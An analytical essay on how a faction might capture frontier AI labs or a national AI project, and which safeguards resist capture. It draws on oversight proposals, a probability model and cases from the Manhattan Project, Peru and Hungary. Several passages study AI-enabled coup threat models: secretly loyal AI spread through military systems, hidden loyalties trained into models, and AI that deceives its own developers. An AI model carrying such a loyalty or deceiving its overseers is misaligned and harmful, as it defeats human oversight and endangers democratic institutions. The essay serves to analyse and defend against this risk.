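A government may not need to seize or merge the companies. *Soft Nationalization*, an analysis of how the US government might control AI labs, describes a gradual process in which officials use more of their many ways to influence a lab as their national security concerns grow, with full nationalisation only as a last resort. One of its researchers, replying to a reader, distinguished owning frontier AI from controlling it and suggested that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* likewise warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

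Officials have practical reasons to avoid a merger. It could slow research while the companies combined their staff and computers, and the owners would probably sue. Several contractors could meet the government's needs without either problem. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that if AGI turns out to be an ingredient in thousands of products, a government can protect its military uses without controlling everyone who makes or buys it.

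A faction would also have reason to leave the companies separate, because a forced merger would be hard to hide, while a private understanding between officials and six chief executives might alarm nobody. An official could ask each company to keep the government informed and hint that refusal would bring closer regulation. The companies would keep their names and go on competing for customers, so the public might believe that all six were still independent.

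Government shareholding is a more open method. In June, Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies, while his former AI adviser David Sacks warned against them. An ordinary stake might give the government less control than its size suggests. If the government bought a tenth of Anthropic's ordinary shares, it couldn't outvote the founders or choose the trust's directors. It would need special veto rights or leverage over the founders.

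A president would have little time to control six companies continuously, so this kind of influence is better suited to a single demand. The evidence on how often companies give in is mixed, but Davidson expects them to be in a weak position. He told Filan that a few companies might have trouble refusing if the executive branch demanded AI without safeguards for use across the government and the military.

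Davidson would still prefer several companies, under regulation that required them to be open about how they train and use their systems, to a single project. But he thinks a single project designed very carefully to prevent coups could be an improvement, because the present arrangement has so few protections.

### Taking only the leading firm

On this argument, a faction would need to control only the leading company, not the whole industry or the government. It would use that company's AI before anyone else had an equally capable one. The other companies' separate boards and owners would be no obstacle, because the faction would never need their consent. At a company with a dominant founder, a handful of people might be enough.

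The faction would need a large enough lead and a way to turn it into lasting power. It might do this by spreading secretly loyal AI through the armed forces. In Filan's interview, Davidson suggested that 10% of military AI systems might be enough, provided that the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

He also said this would be hard, because military equipment will probably run on hundreds of specialised systems, and the company's main model would have to help design them so that they all stayed under the faction's control. Contractors and military reviewers might notice a flaw, especially since they already look for Chinese interference. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up", and then wondered whether it should be higher because a coup could come from either a company or a president.

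### When rivals and the state can stop an executive

An executive who captures one firm still has to deal with the other firms and the government. Suppose the head of one company tells a loyal team to use its newest model to hack legislators and blackmail them. The other companies may detect the hacking and warn the victims. The police can arrest the executive, possibly within a week, even if the executive has full control of the board. The government can also cancel the company's contracts and ask a court to freeze its accounts.

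This is a good reply if the executive acts alone and the other developers have comparable AI. Davidson thinks even two separate labs would provide much of the benefit, since one company's AI could have the power to shut down a military robot that the other company's AI operated.

Filan suggested another obstacle. An executive who built an AI with a hidden loyalty would know that it could deceive people, and might worry that it was deceiving the executive too. Davidson agreed that this could deter someone who took the danger seriously. But he expects companies to deploy AI widely whether or not they have solved this problem, so an executive already comfortable with that risk might not find a coup much more frightening.

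The reply is weaker if the rivals depend on the captured company. Anthropic competes with xAI but had a contract to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios. A company might hesitate to accuse the owner of computers it relies on. Investment can also weaken rivalry. Amazon and Google each hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal, and Google trains its own frontier AI. A large shareholder has reason to investigate misconduct early, but also to keep a scandal quiet.

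The government can also come to depend on the captured company. If the armed forces ran their logistics on its AI, switching the AI off during an emergency might leave them unable to move. Officials who suspected the company would have to prove their case quickly, and competitors' models might be too far behind to help analyze the evidence. An executive could wait to act until the government had no easy replacement for the company's AI.

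The reply would fail entirely if the executive and the president were allies. The executive would supply the AI, and the president could call off the investigators and tell the armed forces to accept the systems. The other companies would still have their own models, but their regulator would be protecting the competitor they accused, and the president could threaten their contracts if they continued.

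## The view that internal design matters more than the number of projects

An alliance between a president and the head of an AI organisation would be dangerous whether the country had one project or six. Some researchers therefore care less about the number of projects than about the rules inside each one, such as those on who can give the AI orders and who has to approve them.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson lean towards several labs, but in their 2024 paper for Forethought they say the two arrangements are hard to compare overall, and that it is much easier to rank versions of the same arrangement. A single project could be a monopoly that gives unchecked power to a small group with influence in the government, or it could be an accountable body whose leaders face thorough checks. Several labs could work under rules that reliably prevent disasters, or under rules that prevent none and waste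 safety researchers' time.

The researchers point out that a good national project and a good system of private labs probably both depend on the same government doing its job well. A government that would design a national project carelessly would probably regulate private labs carelessly too. The threat of capture makes this harder, because the officials who maintain a safeguard may include the people it is supposed to restrain. The value of a safeguard therefore depends on who could remove it and what they would lose by doing so.

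### Limiting what a single project may do

Developers first pre-train a frontier model on a huge quantity of data to give it general abilities, then train it further for particular jobs, such as writing software. Forethought suggests letting a national project do only pre-training and safety testing. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The government could also bar the project from making money, buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians.

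A director who wanted political power would then have a very capable model but no customers and no advertising budget. Engineers at the companies would work with a similar model every day, so more outsiders would understand it. But the limits are weaker than they seem, because the project has to adapt a model for dangerous tasks and test it to find out whether it is dangerous. Its staff would therefore still have the hacking and research systems that a faction would most want. A hidden loyalty that the project built in during pre-training might also reach every company's products.

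Congress could repeal the limits, and a president might bypass them by ordering the project to adapt one model for an urgent military need. The companies would lose business and complain if the project openly began selling its own products, but no outsider would have an obvious reason to complain if a director secretly used the best model for political work while the companies received their usual supply.

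### Requiring several people to agree

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts to oversee a national project. Congress would give the board the legal power to block the training of a larger model or the use of a new one inside the project. At each checkpoint, such as the end of pre-training or a request to connect the model to another system, technical teams would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue. Approval would require a supermajority of the board.

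She suggests that the government could choose an AI board's members much as it chooses those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which monitors nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. If the AI board followed that pattern, the president's party could approve a new model alone under a simple majority rule, but not if approval required four votes out of five.

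Hastings-Woodhouse designed these measures mainly to prevent accidents and leaves concentration of power outside her paper's scope. She would limit the board to technical safety, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful itself. The board would therefore have no vote if a faction used a reliable model to plan a campaign against the opposition, unless the model needed new permissions.

Any member of staff could also halt training for up to an hour, just as anyone on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from someone senior, to limit sabotage. An engineer who noticed colleagues training a hidden loyalty into a model could stop them for an hour, but if the project's leaders belonged to the faction, they could restart the work. Halting training also wouldn't stop people from misusing a finished model.

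Only Congress could abolish the board, but a president could leave seats empty or nominate loyal experts. Senators who went along with this might face little political backlash if the board's work was secret. A director could even more easily undermine the staff's power to halt training by moving the first person who used it to a dull job.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws ideas from nuclear weapons. Harris and Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a national project might work. They assume that several people should have to approve major decisions independently, but leave open how many people and which decisions.

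The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because misuse of an AI is harder to spot. The operators of a nuclear weapon choose little more than where to aim it and whether to launch it, so a second officer can easily see what the first is doing. A user can ask an AI for almost anything, and a harmless-looking request for officials' travel plans might be one step in a coup. Somebody would have to check the instructions as well as the identity of the people giving them. Harris and Harris would also forbid anyone to query an AI alone if tests showed that it was very persuasive, because it might talk its user into something.

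They see a conflict between oversight and secrecy. Each additional person who must approve a decision might also leak it, so good security tends to keep the controlling group small. They still want the chain of command in place before the project has powerful systems, because otherwise a small group could corrupt the project before anyone had the authority to stop it.

A director can ignore an approval rule that exists only on paper. But if the software won't run without three people's keys, the director must win over two colleagues, replace them, or find an engineer who will alter the software, and each option reveals the plan to at least one more person. Forethought likewise thinks no leader acting alone could remove technically enforced restrictions.

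### Oversight by legislators, courts and allies

Forethought's 2025 paper recommends that legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments oversee any single project. Legislators from every major party would learn what the project's AI can do and who is using it, and independent auditors would have enough access to verify this information. Harris and Harris add that overseers should talk to the researchers directly and constantly. Dozens of people in government and the labs had complained to them that officials don't get the full picture, which Harris and Harris blame on company policy teams that filter what officials hear.

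The argument for including allies is partly statistical. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want it than a leader picked at random. Suppose five countries ran a project by majority vote, and each leader had an independent 10% chance of wanting to seize power. The chance that at least three wanted to would be about 0.9%. Each government would also have reason to watch the others, for fear that they might use the project to dominate it.

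The 10% is only an illustration, and the leaders' ambitions might not be independent if similar political movements won elections in several countries. The location of the computers is a bigger problem. If all five governments had votes but the data centres were in Nevada, an American president could ignore a vote and keep the machines. This would cause a quarrel with the four allies, which might matter a lot if they supplied money or essential parts, but very little if the president expected AI to make them unnecessary.

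Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a precedent. In it, the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent.

### Giving a company and the government a veto over each other

With separate labs, a private company and the government can each hold a veto over the other. Forethought recommends contracts under which either side could stop a particularly dangerous project or use of AI, and thinks this would be relatively easy to implement. For example, the company could refuse to supply a model without safeguards, and the Pentagon could refuse any update that its own staff hadn't tested. A chief executive who wanted to install a hidden loyalty in a model would have to get it past the military's testers, and an official who wanted to spy on political opponents would need the company's agreement.

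Either side can give up its veto. The company might trade its veto for a larger contract, or the government might let the contract expire and buy from someone else. The government can easily change suppliers when several labs make similar models, so competition makes it harder for a faction to control all the country's AI but also weakens any one company's veto. If the official and the chief executive are allies, neither will use their veto.

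Forethought also suggests that labs should need a central body's approval before they train a much more capable model. This would make it harder for one lab to build a large lead in secret. But whoever controlled the central body could delay one company's next model and approve a friendlier company's. A president with that control would have a single way to pressure every lab.

Another proposal would spread AI capabilities without giving anyone the power to approve or refuse. The leading developer would have to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. (Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods.) A faction that captured the leader would then face rivals who were not far behind. A regulator could quietly stop enforcing the rule, but the rivals would notice as soon as the weights stopped arriving, and they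 would have good reason to sue. But more companies would hold copies of powerful models, which would give thieves more places to try.

### Foreign shareholders as protection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a different way to protect AI companies from governments, which he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop advanced AI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would still regulate the companies and could block an unsafe model, but it would promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise them.

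Bostrom hopes that wide ownership would give powerful people at home and abroad a personal reason to defend the companies' property rights. If American pension funds, European governments and Chinese investors all owned part of a company, a president who seized it would anger all of them. He also suggests spreading data centres across several countries, so that other governments could seize the machines on their territory if the United States broke its promises. Several parties might even share a way to disable important chips remotely.

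These measures would discourage an open seizure. They would do less to stop a private bargain in which a company gives officials special access and receives contracts that raise its share price. Foreign shareholders might never hear of the bargain, and they would profit from it even if they did. They may also have few votes. At SpaceX, for example, all the other investors together could not outvote Elon Musk. Bostrom would like votes widely spread, but one version of his model includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each.

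The deterrent also weakens as AI gets more powerful. A president would not risk a collapse in foreign investment for a better chatbot, but a faction might if it expected AI to give it permanent control of the country.

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, and his model could make either arrangement harder to nationalise. He suggests checking a company's own leaders through stronger corporate governance, such as a board that meets more often and has its own resources for oversight. A founder who controlled the board could reverse these changes by electing different directors.

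### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

Congress controls public spending, so in principle it could have stopped the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the atomic bomb, but hardly any of its members knew what they were paying for. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson explains that officials at first took money Congress had approved for other purposes, including funds for the Army Corps of Engineers. In 1944 they asked congressional leaders for $800 million, which went into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members knew about it. Edmondson read the records of the floor debates and found no real discussion of the bill's contents.

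A larger group knew that a secret project existed but not what it was for, and Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, handled their questions. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) reported recently telling a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion. He refused to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee showed no sign of opposition.

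Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who often investigated waste at military sites, was harder to satisfy. He wanted to visit the site in Tennessee and said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself didn't know the nature of the project. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and factories, which he believed would satisfy him "for the time being". Engel visited Tennessee only after President Roosevelt's death.

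Harry Truman, then a senator, also tried and failed to investigate the Manhattan Project. His committee decided to visit the project's site in Washington State, but the War Department refused. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop his investigation.

The country was at war, and these records don't suggest that the project's managers wanted power for themselves. But the episode shows that Congress's control of spending may not be a reliable check. Patterson counted 120,000 workers on the project, and the members of Congress who funded it could learn little more than what the roads cost. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) describes the project as a template for later secret programmes, with their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.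 Officials investigated more than 1,500 leaks during the project, but this gave Congress no real oversight.

A national AI project would be harder to hide. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that foreign intelligence services would notice how much electricity it used. Congress would therefore probably know that the project existed and roughly where it was. But Congress might still not know who was using the newest model or what for, which are the facts that would reveal a capture.

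### The dismissal of the inspectors general

An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and abuse inside a federal department and has a legal right to see its records. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a national AI project might have a special inspector general, as the reconstruction of Afghanistan did. If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's existing inspector general might oversee it too.

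President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, including Robert Storch, who held the Pentagon post. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that the only reason he gave was "changing priorities". Congress had tried to prevent this by requiring a president to give it 30 days' notice and reasons. The Washington Times (2025) recounts that Trump dismissed two inspectors general in 2020 and rebuffed lawmakers who wanted fuller reasons. In 2022 Congress tightened the law to require a substantive reason specific to each case.

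Storch and seven others sued in February. On 24 September, eight months after the dismissals, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to give them their jobs back. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported that she found missing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* adds her reasoning that if she reinstated them, the president could notify Congress and remove them again 30 days later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* page lists the case as ongoing.

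Even the tightened law therefore gave inspectors general very little protection. To comply, a president only had to send a letter giving reasons and wait a month. Trump did not comply, and no one was reinstated as a result. A faction that captured an AI project might need much less than eight months to achieve its aims. Internal auditors at a private company may be even easier to remove, because a chief executive who controls the board doesn't have to notify Congress.

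Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards but thinks the safeguards would still reduce the risk. Some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, and a safeguard that costs little to run is harder to argue against. The dismissals also attracted immediate attention. If a president dismissed the inspector general of a national AI project, legislators and journalists would at least know to ask why.

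### Staff who refuse

A faction needs people to train the altered model, delete the access records or turn the auditors away. Forethought observes that even dictators rely on others in this way. If enough employees refuse, the plan can fail even when the faction controls every senior post.

Refusing would probably be easier at a private lab. An engineer who resigned could take valuable skills to a competitor, which would give the employer a reason to listen. An engineer who resigned from a single national project could not do frontier work anywhere else in the country, and might be prosecuted for telling a journalist why they left. But private labs can also silence people. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

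The Manhattan Project shows that a late protest may achieve little. Many of its scientists objected to using the bomb against Japan, and some signed a petition or contributed to a critical report. Four physicists formally advised the committee that considered using it, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that they were not full members and that their advice was not binding. By then the scientists had nearly finished the bomb, so the government no longer needed their cooperation to use it.

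Automation could make refusal by staff much less effective, whether there is one national project or many private labs. Forethought imagines a company that builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to also refuse unethical instructions, but managers argue that this would harm productivity. The AI later obeys an order to put a hidden loyalty into the next model, because no law forbids doing so. A human team might have refused the order or told someone about it.

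AI already does a substantial part of the work at frontier labs. Employees at these labs told Harris and Harris in February 2025 that AI was writing as much as half of their lab's code. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

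The 26% figure does not measure the share of employees whose refusal no longer matters. Suppose a faction needs 20 engineers to build a hidden loyalty, and AI can do the work of 17 of them. The faction then has to win over only three people, even if the rest of the company has barely changed. A lab could also automate nine-tenths of its research and still have a strong check if several independent people had to approve every training run.

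Forethought would preserve that check by having different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and by having several people review all the code. Such rules slow development, so a chief executive losing to a competitor would be tempted to drop them, and the director of a national project could cite competition with China to justify doing the same. Neither would need anyone's permission unless a law or contract required the rules.

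AI systems might also refuse to help with a coup. Forethought wants developers to train them to reject such requests and to alert independent people when someone makes one. Anyone who could secretly retrain the model could remove this behaviour, so the researchers suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and keeping copies in several safe places. Auditors could then detect any later change to the model, but the fingerprint would not reveal a hidden loyalty that was already there.

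## How much protection comes from having several targets

Fingerprints, approval rules and auditors make a single organisation harder to capture. Having several organisations adds protection only if some resist when others are captured. How much it adds depends on how likely the others are to be captured if one is, and on what the faction wants from them.

### A calculation with invented numbers

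Suppose a faction tries to capture each of a country's n labs, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. The faction captures all the labs with probability p^n and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With five labs and p = 0.5, it has about a 3% chance of capturing all five and about a 97% chance of capturing at least one, which would give it a willing supplier of AI.

The labs may also face a common pressure. Suppose a president threatens to cut off every lab's supply of chips, and this makes them all give in with probability c. If the threat fails, the faction tries each lab separately, as before. The chance that all the labs fall is then c + (1 − c)p^n, or about 42% when c = 0.4.

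Suppose also that a single national project would be captured with probability 0.3, which is lower than the figure for one lab, assuming a government would guard its own project better than a company guards itself. Against a faction that wants total control, five labs are then safer than one project only if c is below about 0.28.

| What the faction needs | Five labs, c = 0 | Five labs, c = 0.2 | Five labs, c = 0.4 | Single project |
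|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | 3% | 23% | 42% | 30% |
| The leading developer | 50% | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| Any one developer | 97% | 98% | 98% | 30% |

In this model, adding labs soon stops helping much. If c is 0.4, going from five labs to ten lowers the chance of total capture only from 42% to 40%, because ten labs are as exposed to the common threat as five. Halving c while keeping five labs lowers the chance of total capture to 23%. Limiting what a president can threaten would therefore protect better against the president than adding labs.

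All these inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the single project would fall with probability 0.5, five labs are safer only if c is below about 0.48. If it would fall with probability 0.1, they are safer only if c is below about 0.07. How easily each lab falls matters too. Five independent labs that each fall with probability 0.8 would all fall about 33% of the time, which is slightly worse than the single project even without any common pressure.

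The model also treats 0.3 and c as unrelated, which they probably aren't. A president who could coerce five companies with one threat could probably also easily coerce a director the president had appointed. If so, the conditions that make c high would also raise the risk to a single project, and separate labs would compare better with a single project than the table shows.

The model leaves out several other things. Real labs differ, and a faction would start with the weakest or the friendliest. A failed attempt at one lab might warn the others, while a success might give the faction an AI system that helps it capture the rest. A faction that divides its attention among five labs may do worse at each. More labs also means more chief executives, each of whom might form a faction. Finally, the model gives only the chance of capture, and capturing one lab of five may do far less damage than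 capturing a country's only project.

### Why silencing everyone gets expensive

The calculation takes p as given, but the price of winning over one organisation can depend on what the others do. Besley and Prat's *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (2006) shows how this might work for the news media. In their model, a government wants to hide bad news before an election. If the politician in office is bad, there is some chance that all n of the country's news outlets get proof of it. They can't invent stories, so the government only has to suppress true ones. It privately offers each outlet a payment for its silence. Each outlet accepts or publishes, and then people vote.

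Outlets make money from a scandal by attracting an audience, whose total value is a. If m outlets publish, they share the audience equally and each earns a/m, so an outlet that publishes alone earns a. When the government tries to buy every outlet's silence, each outlet expects the others to stay silent and therefore expects to earn a if it refuses and publishes. It will turn down any offer worth less than that.

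A government may also struggle to get money to an outlet without breaking the law or attracting attention. Besley and Prat represent this with a transaction cost, τ, which is the number of dollars the government must spend for each dollar of benefit the outlet receives. Silencing one outlet therefore costs τa, and silencing all of them costs nτa. If staying in office is worth r to the politician, the government silences the media when nτa is at most r. When nτa is greater, the government pays nobody, because a single honest outlet is enough to inform every voter.

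For example, suppose the audience for a scandal is worth $10 million, the government must spend $2 to deliver $1 to an outlet, and staying in office is worth $70 million to the politician. Each outlet must receive the full $10 million to stay silent, because it could earn that much by being the only one to publish. Silencing each outlet therefore costs the government $20 million. The government would pay $60 million to silence three outlets but not $80 million to silence four, so with four outlets the story comes out. If all four publish, each earns only $2.5 million from it.

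Besley and Prat's data fit the theory but don't prove it. In a sample of 88 countries, they compared those where the top five newspapers had more than 75% of the market with the rest. Heads of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years in the concentrated markets and 5.3 years in the others. Corruption was also worse in the concentrated markets, by a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 6. They warn against reading this as cause and effect. A leader who has long held power has had more opportunity to concentrate the press.

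In Besley and Prat's model, the transaction cost of bribing an outlet depends on who owns it. They expect it to be lowest for most state-owned media and highest for private media with many shareholders. It is also low when an owner has other businesses that the government can help, since a favourable regulation can serve as a bribe. AI companies therefore look easy to bribe, because officials can offer them contracts, chips and lenient rules, all of which have an innocent explanation.

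The economists also consider outlets that spend different amounts on reporting. Only the best-staffed outlets discover a well-hidden scandal, so a government has to pay only those. Similarly, if only three labs have the expertise to recognise a sophisticated hidden loyalty, a faction has to worry about only those three, even if the country also has fifty smaller AI companies.

One uncaptured AI lab can't end a capture the way one honest newspaper does in the model, where the newspaper tells all the voters and they remove the politician. The lab might raise the alarm and help repair the networks that a captured system is attacking, but the captured system would keep running until someone with authority over it, or physical access to its computers, turned it off.

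A lab may also gain less by refusing than a newspaper does. If four labs secretly give a faction special access, their customers have no reason to move to the fifth. If the demand is public, the fifth lab might attract customers who distrust the other four, but it might also lose its government work to them for refusing.

The model also covers only payments, but a faction can use threats. Bribing five labs costs five times as much as bribing one, but a president can threaten all five with the same new export rule. If they all give in, the president never has to impose the rule or deal with the consequences. Having many labs is therefore probably a better defence against a faction that has to buy cooperation than against one that can compel it.

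Having more labs raises the price for a faction that needs all of them, but can lower it for a faction that needs only one. Suppose the leaders of five labs would supply a domestic propaganda system for $40 million, $60 million, $90 million, $150 million and $300 million. A faction that needs all five must pay at least $640 million, but a faction that needs one pays $40 million. The most scrupulous leader's price has no effect on what the second faction pays. A leader who might have refused on principle also knows that refusal won't stop the system from being built, which makes it easier to agree.

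### What Peru paid for silence

In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's secret-police chief, ran the country in the name of President Alberto Fujimori. Peru had opposition parties, regular elections, safeguards for judges and a free press. Montesinos bribed judges, politicians and the owners of news media, and kept detailed records of the deals, some on video. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used the prices in those records to estimate which institution had restrained the government most. They assumed Montesinos would pay more to disable a stronger check.

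Montesinos paid the owner of a television channel about 100 times what he paid a judge or a politician. Judges received between one and a half and four times their official salaries, according to Infospigot's *Monetizing Democracy*, a blog post that quotes McMillan and Zoido's study. The bribe for one channel was five times the total for all the opposition politicians he bribed. One station signed a contract that gave him direct editorial control over its daily newscasts. McMillan and Zoido conclude that the news media were the strongest check on the government.

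Besley and Prat's theory would predict this pattern. A government that needs a few more votes in a legislature can pass over any politician who asks for too much and approach another, so politicians compete to be bought. But if it needs every large television channel to stay silent, it can't pass over any owner, so each one can demand a high price.

However, the size of a bribe is an imperfect measure of how well the recipient could check the government's power, because it also depends on how rich the recipient already was. McMillan and Zoido remark that a few thousand dollars a month might not have impressed a wealthy channel owner. A judge might have been just as dangerous to Montesinos but willing to accept less. The records also come from one government in one decade, and they show what he paid the people who accepted, not how much more he would have had to pay someone who refused.

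Peru is evidence against relying on formal independence. The judges, politicians and broadcasters had separate jobs, separate legal protections and different reasons to resist, yet one official with enough money corrupted people in all three groups. Their independence on paper did not make p small in the calculation above, but the number and variety of targets did make corrupting them more expensive.

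An AI lab would be harder to buy than a television channel in one respect. A channel owner can drop a story with a phone call, and the journalists who object can't broadcast it themselves. A chief executive who wants to misuse a frontier model may need engineers to alter it and keep it running, so the faction might have to win over some of them too. As AI does more of that work, a deal with the lab's owner will increasingly be enough. Cash bribes would also mean little to the owners of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a faction would more likely offer them favorable policies.

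### Rival armed forces

Rulers who fear their own generals often create armed forces outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police force. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It directly tests whether dividing power among rival organisations makes a takeover harder, though only for military takeovers.

The political scientist Erica De Bruin built a dataset of the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, recording who supervised each force, how it was equipped and where it was based. She included failed coups as well as successful ones. De Bruin (2021) points out in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which made it hard to tell whether counterbalancing had kept them there.

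She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had created rival forces. To find out why, she studied 16 attempts in detail, of which 12 failed and four succeeded, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. One possible reason is that plotters find it hard to coordinate, since commanders of separate forces rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did. Another is that a rival force resists because it expects the new regime to disband it. The cases gave much more support to the second explanation.

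But rulers with rival forces did not face fewer attempts. According to a summary of De Bruin's 2018 article by Hamilton College, where she teaches, the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. She thinks officers resent the new rival and act against the ruler who set it up. The evidence can't rule out that rulers instead create new forces because they already expect a coup. New militias and intelligence services were associated with a higher risk of an attempt the next year, but presidential guards and militarised police showed no significant relationship.

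A ruler has to consider both effects. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, so suppose that a ruler without rival forces faces a 10% chance of an attempt each year and that half of the attempts succeed. The yearly chance of losing power to a coup is 5%. If a rival force cuts the success rate to 30%, the ruler is safer as long as the chance of an attempt stays below about 17% a year. (Apart from the rough success rate of one half, these numbers are mine to illustrate the point and don't come from her data.)

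De Bruin also found that an armed rival makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. The Strategy Bridge gives the example of the Dominican Republic, where a 1963 coup was bloodless but a 1965 coup led to civil war. Gutmann, who reviewed the book and works at the University of Hamburg, writes that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He would like to see whether her results on coup success hold up when success is measured differently.

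Rival labs would probably resist for the same reason that rival armed forces do. If a faction captured one lab and used it to take power, the owners and staff of the others could expect to lose their independence, so they would have a strong motive to expose the faction. But they would have fewer means of resisting than a presidential guard, which has its own weapons.

The comparison is much weaker if the president leads the faction. Counterbalancing protects a ruler from the army, but the ruler commands all the rival forces, so it doesn't protect citizens from the ruler. De Bruin says her book is about traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. It does not cover self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes more power. Her results are therefore better evidence that having several labs would hinder an ambitious CEO than that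 it would hinder a president.

Her finding on attempts also suggests a danger in switching arrangements. If the government announced that a national project would take over the work of private labs in a year, a chief executive tempted to misuse a powerful model would have a reason to do it before then.

### How Hungary's newspapers came under one roof

Papers filed in Hungary in November 2018 showed that the owners of eight companies were giving their television channels, radio stations, newspapers and websites to a new foundation, known by its Hungarian initials as KESMA, without asking for payment. IPI's *The rise of KESMA* puts the total at close to 500 outlets, and The Orange Files' *The Central European Press and Media Foundation* gives 476. The Reuters Institute also gives 476 but calls them media companies. "Outlets" is probably the better word, since only eight companies handed them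 over.

In December Viktor Orbán's government declared the merger a matter of "strategic national importance", which let the foundation avoid an investigation by the competition authority. Hundreds of outlets had come under one board in a few weeks.

Orbán's allies had captured most of these outlets before the donation, so the hundreds of targets did not all fall at once. Fox Business' *Huge pro-government media conglomerate formed in Hungary* reported at the time that his allies had bought or founded most of the donated publications in the previous few years. After falling out with Lajos Simicska, the businessman who had controlled the media friendly to Orbán's party, Orbán urged wealthy supporters in a television interview to invest in the press, saying that this "cannot be a task for the government".

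Several of those supporters depended on the state for their wealth. The construction businessman Lőrinc Mészáros, a childhood friend of Orbán, bought most of the local daily newspapers. His companies won government tenders worth €1.67 billion between 2018 and 2020, about 7% of the total. The day before the 2018 election, months before the merger, all the local dailies printed the same interview with Orbán, the leader of Fidesz, under the headline "Both votes for Fidesz".

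State advertising kept these outlets dependent on the government. IPI cites an estimate by the monitoring group Mérték that the government spent about €365 million on advertising in 2020, before discounts. KESMA's companies received 37% of it, and the public broadcaster and other pro-government outlets received another 49%. At several well-known outlets, state advertising made up close to 90% of revenue. An editor at one of them who defied the government for long would have lost most of the outlet's budget.

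The case suggests that the number of labs can overstate how well they are protected from capture. If six AI companies with separate boards depend on the same official for chips and contracts, that official's pressure may be so strong that their number hardly matters. Investors who owe their fortunes to the official could also buy several labs one at a time, without a merger that the public would notice.

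Simicska's break with Orbán shows that a leader who relies on private owners can lose them. Orbán lost the support of established newspapers and a news channel, and his allies had to spend money and several years building a replacement. But Simicska later gave up the fight, and his former outlets also ended up in the foundation.

Control of most of the media did not keep Orbán in power either. Fidesz lost the election of 12 April 2026 to the Tisza party, which won a constitutional majority. Lupa.cz's *Nový maďarský premiér hodlá pozastavit zpravodajství státních médií* reports that Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, said neither state television nor the large commercial stations close to Fidesz had invited him on air in the previous year and a half. Some independent outlets had survived, and journalists who left captured ones had founded others. According to VideoAge International's *Media Evolution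 in Hungary* (2026), the private broadcaster TV2 dismissed its Orbán-loyalist news director after the election and cancelled a programme hostile to Tisza.

Losing state money damaged the old system at least as much as losing office. mitk.am's *Հունգարական լրատվամիջոցները խառնաշփոթի մեջ են* (2026), an article in Armenian, describes the decline of Mediaworks, the company at the centre of the foundation. Once government contracts ran out, Mediaworks shut some titles and dismissed many staff. It also printed and distributed the left-wing newspaper *Népszava*, which lost its print edition when Mediaworks cancelled the contract over a debt of 342 million forints (about €963,000). *Népszava* had its own editors and politics but shared a printer with its opponents, much as rival AI labs may share a cloud provider.

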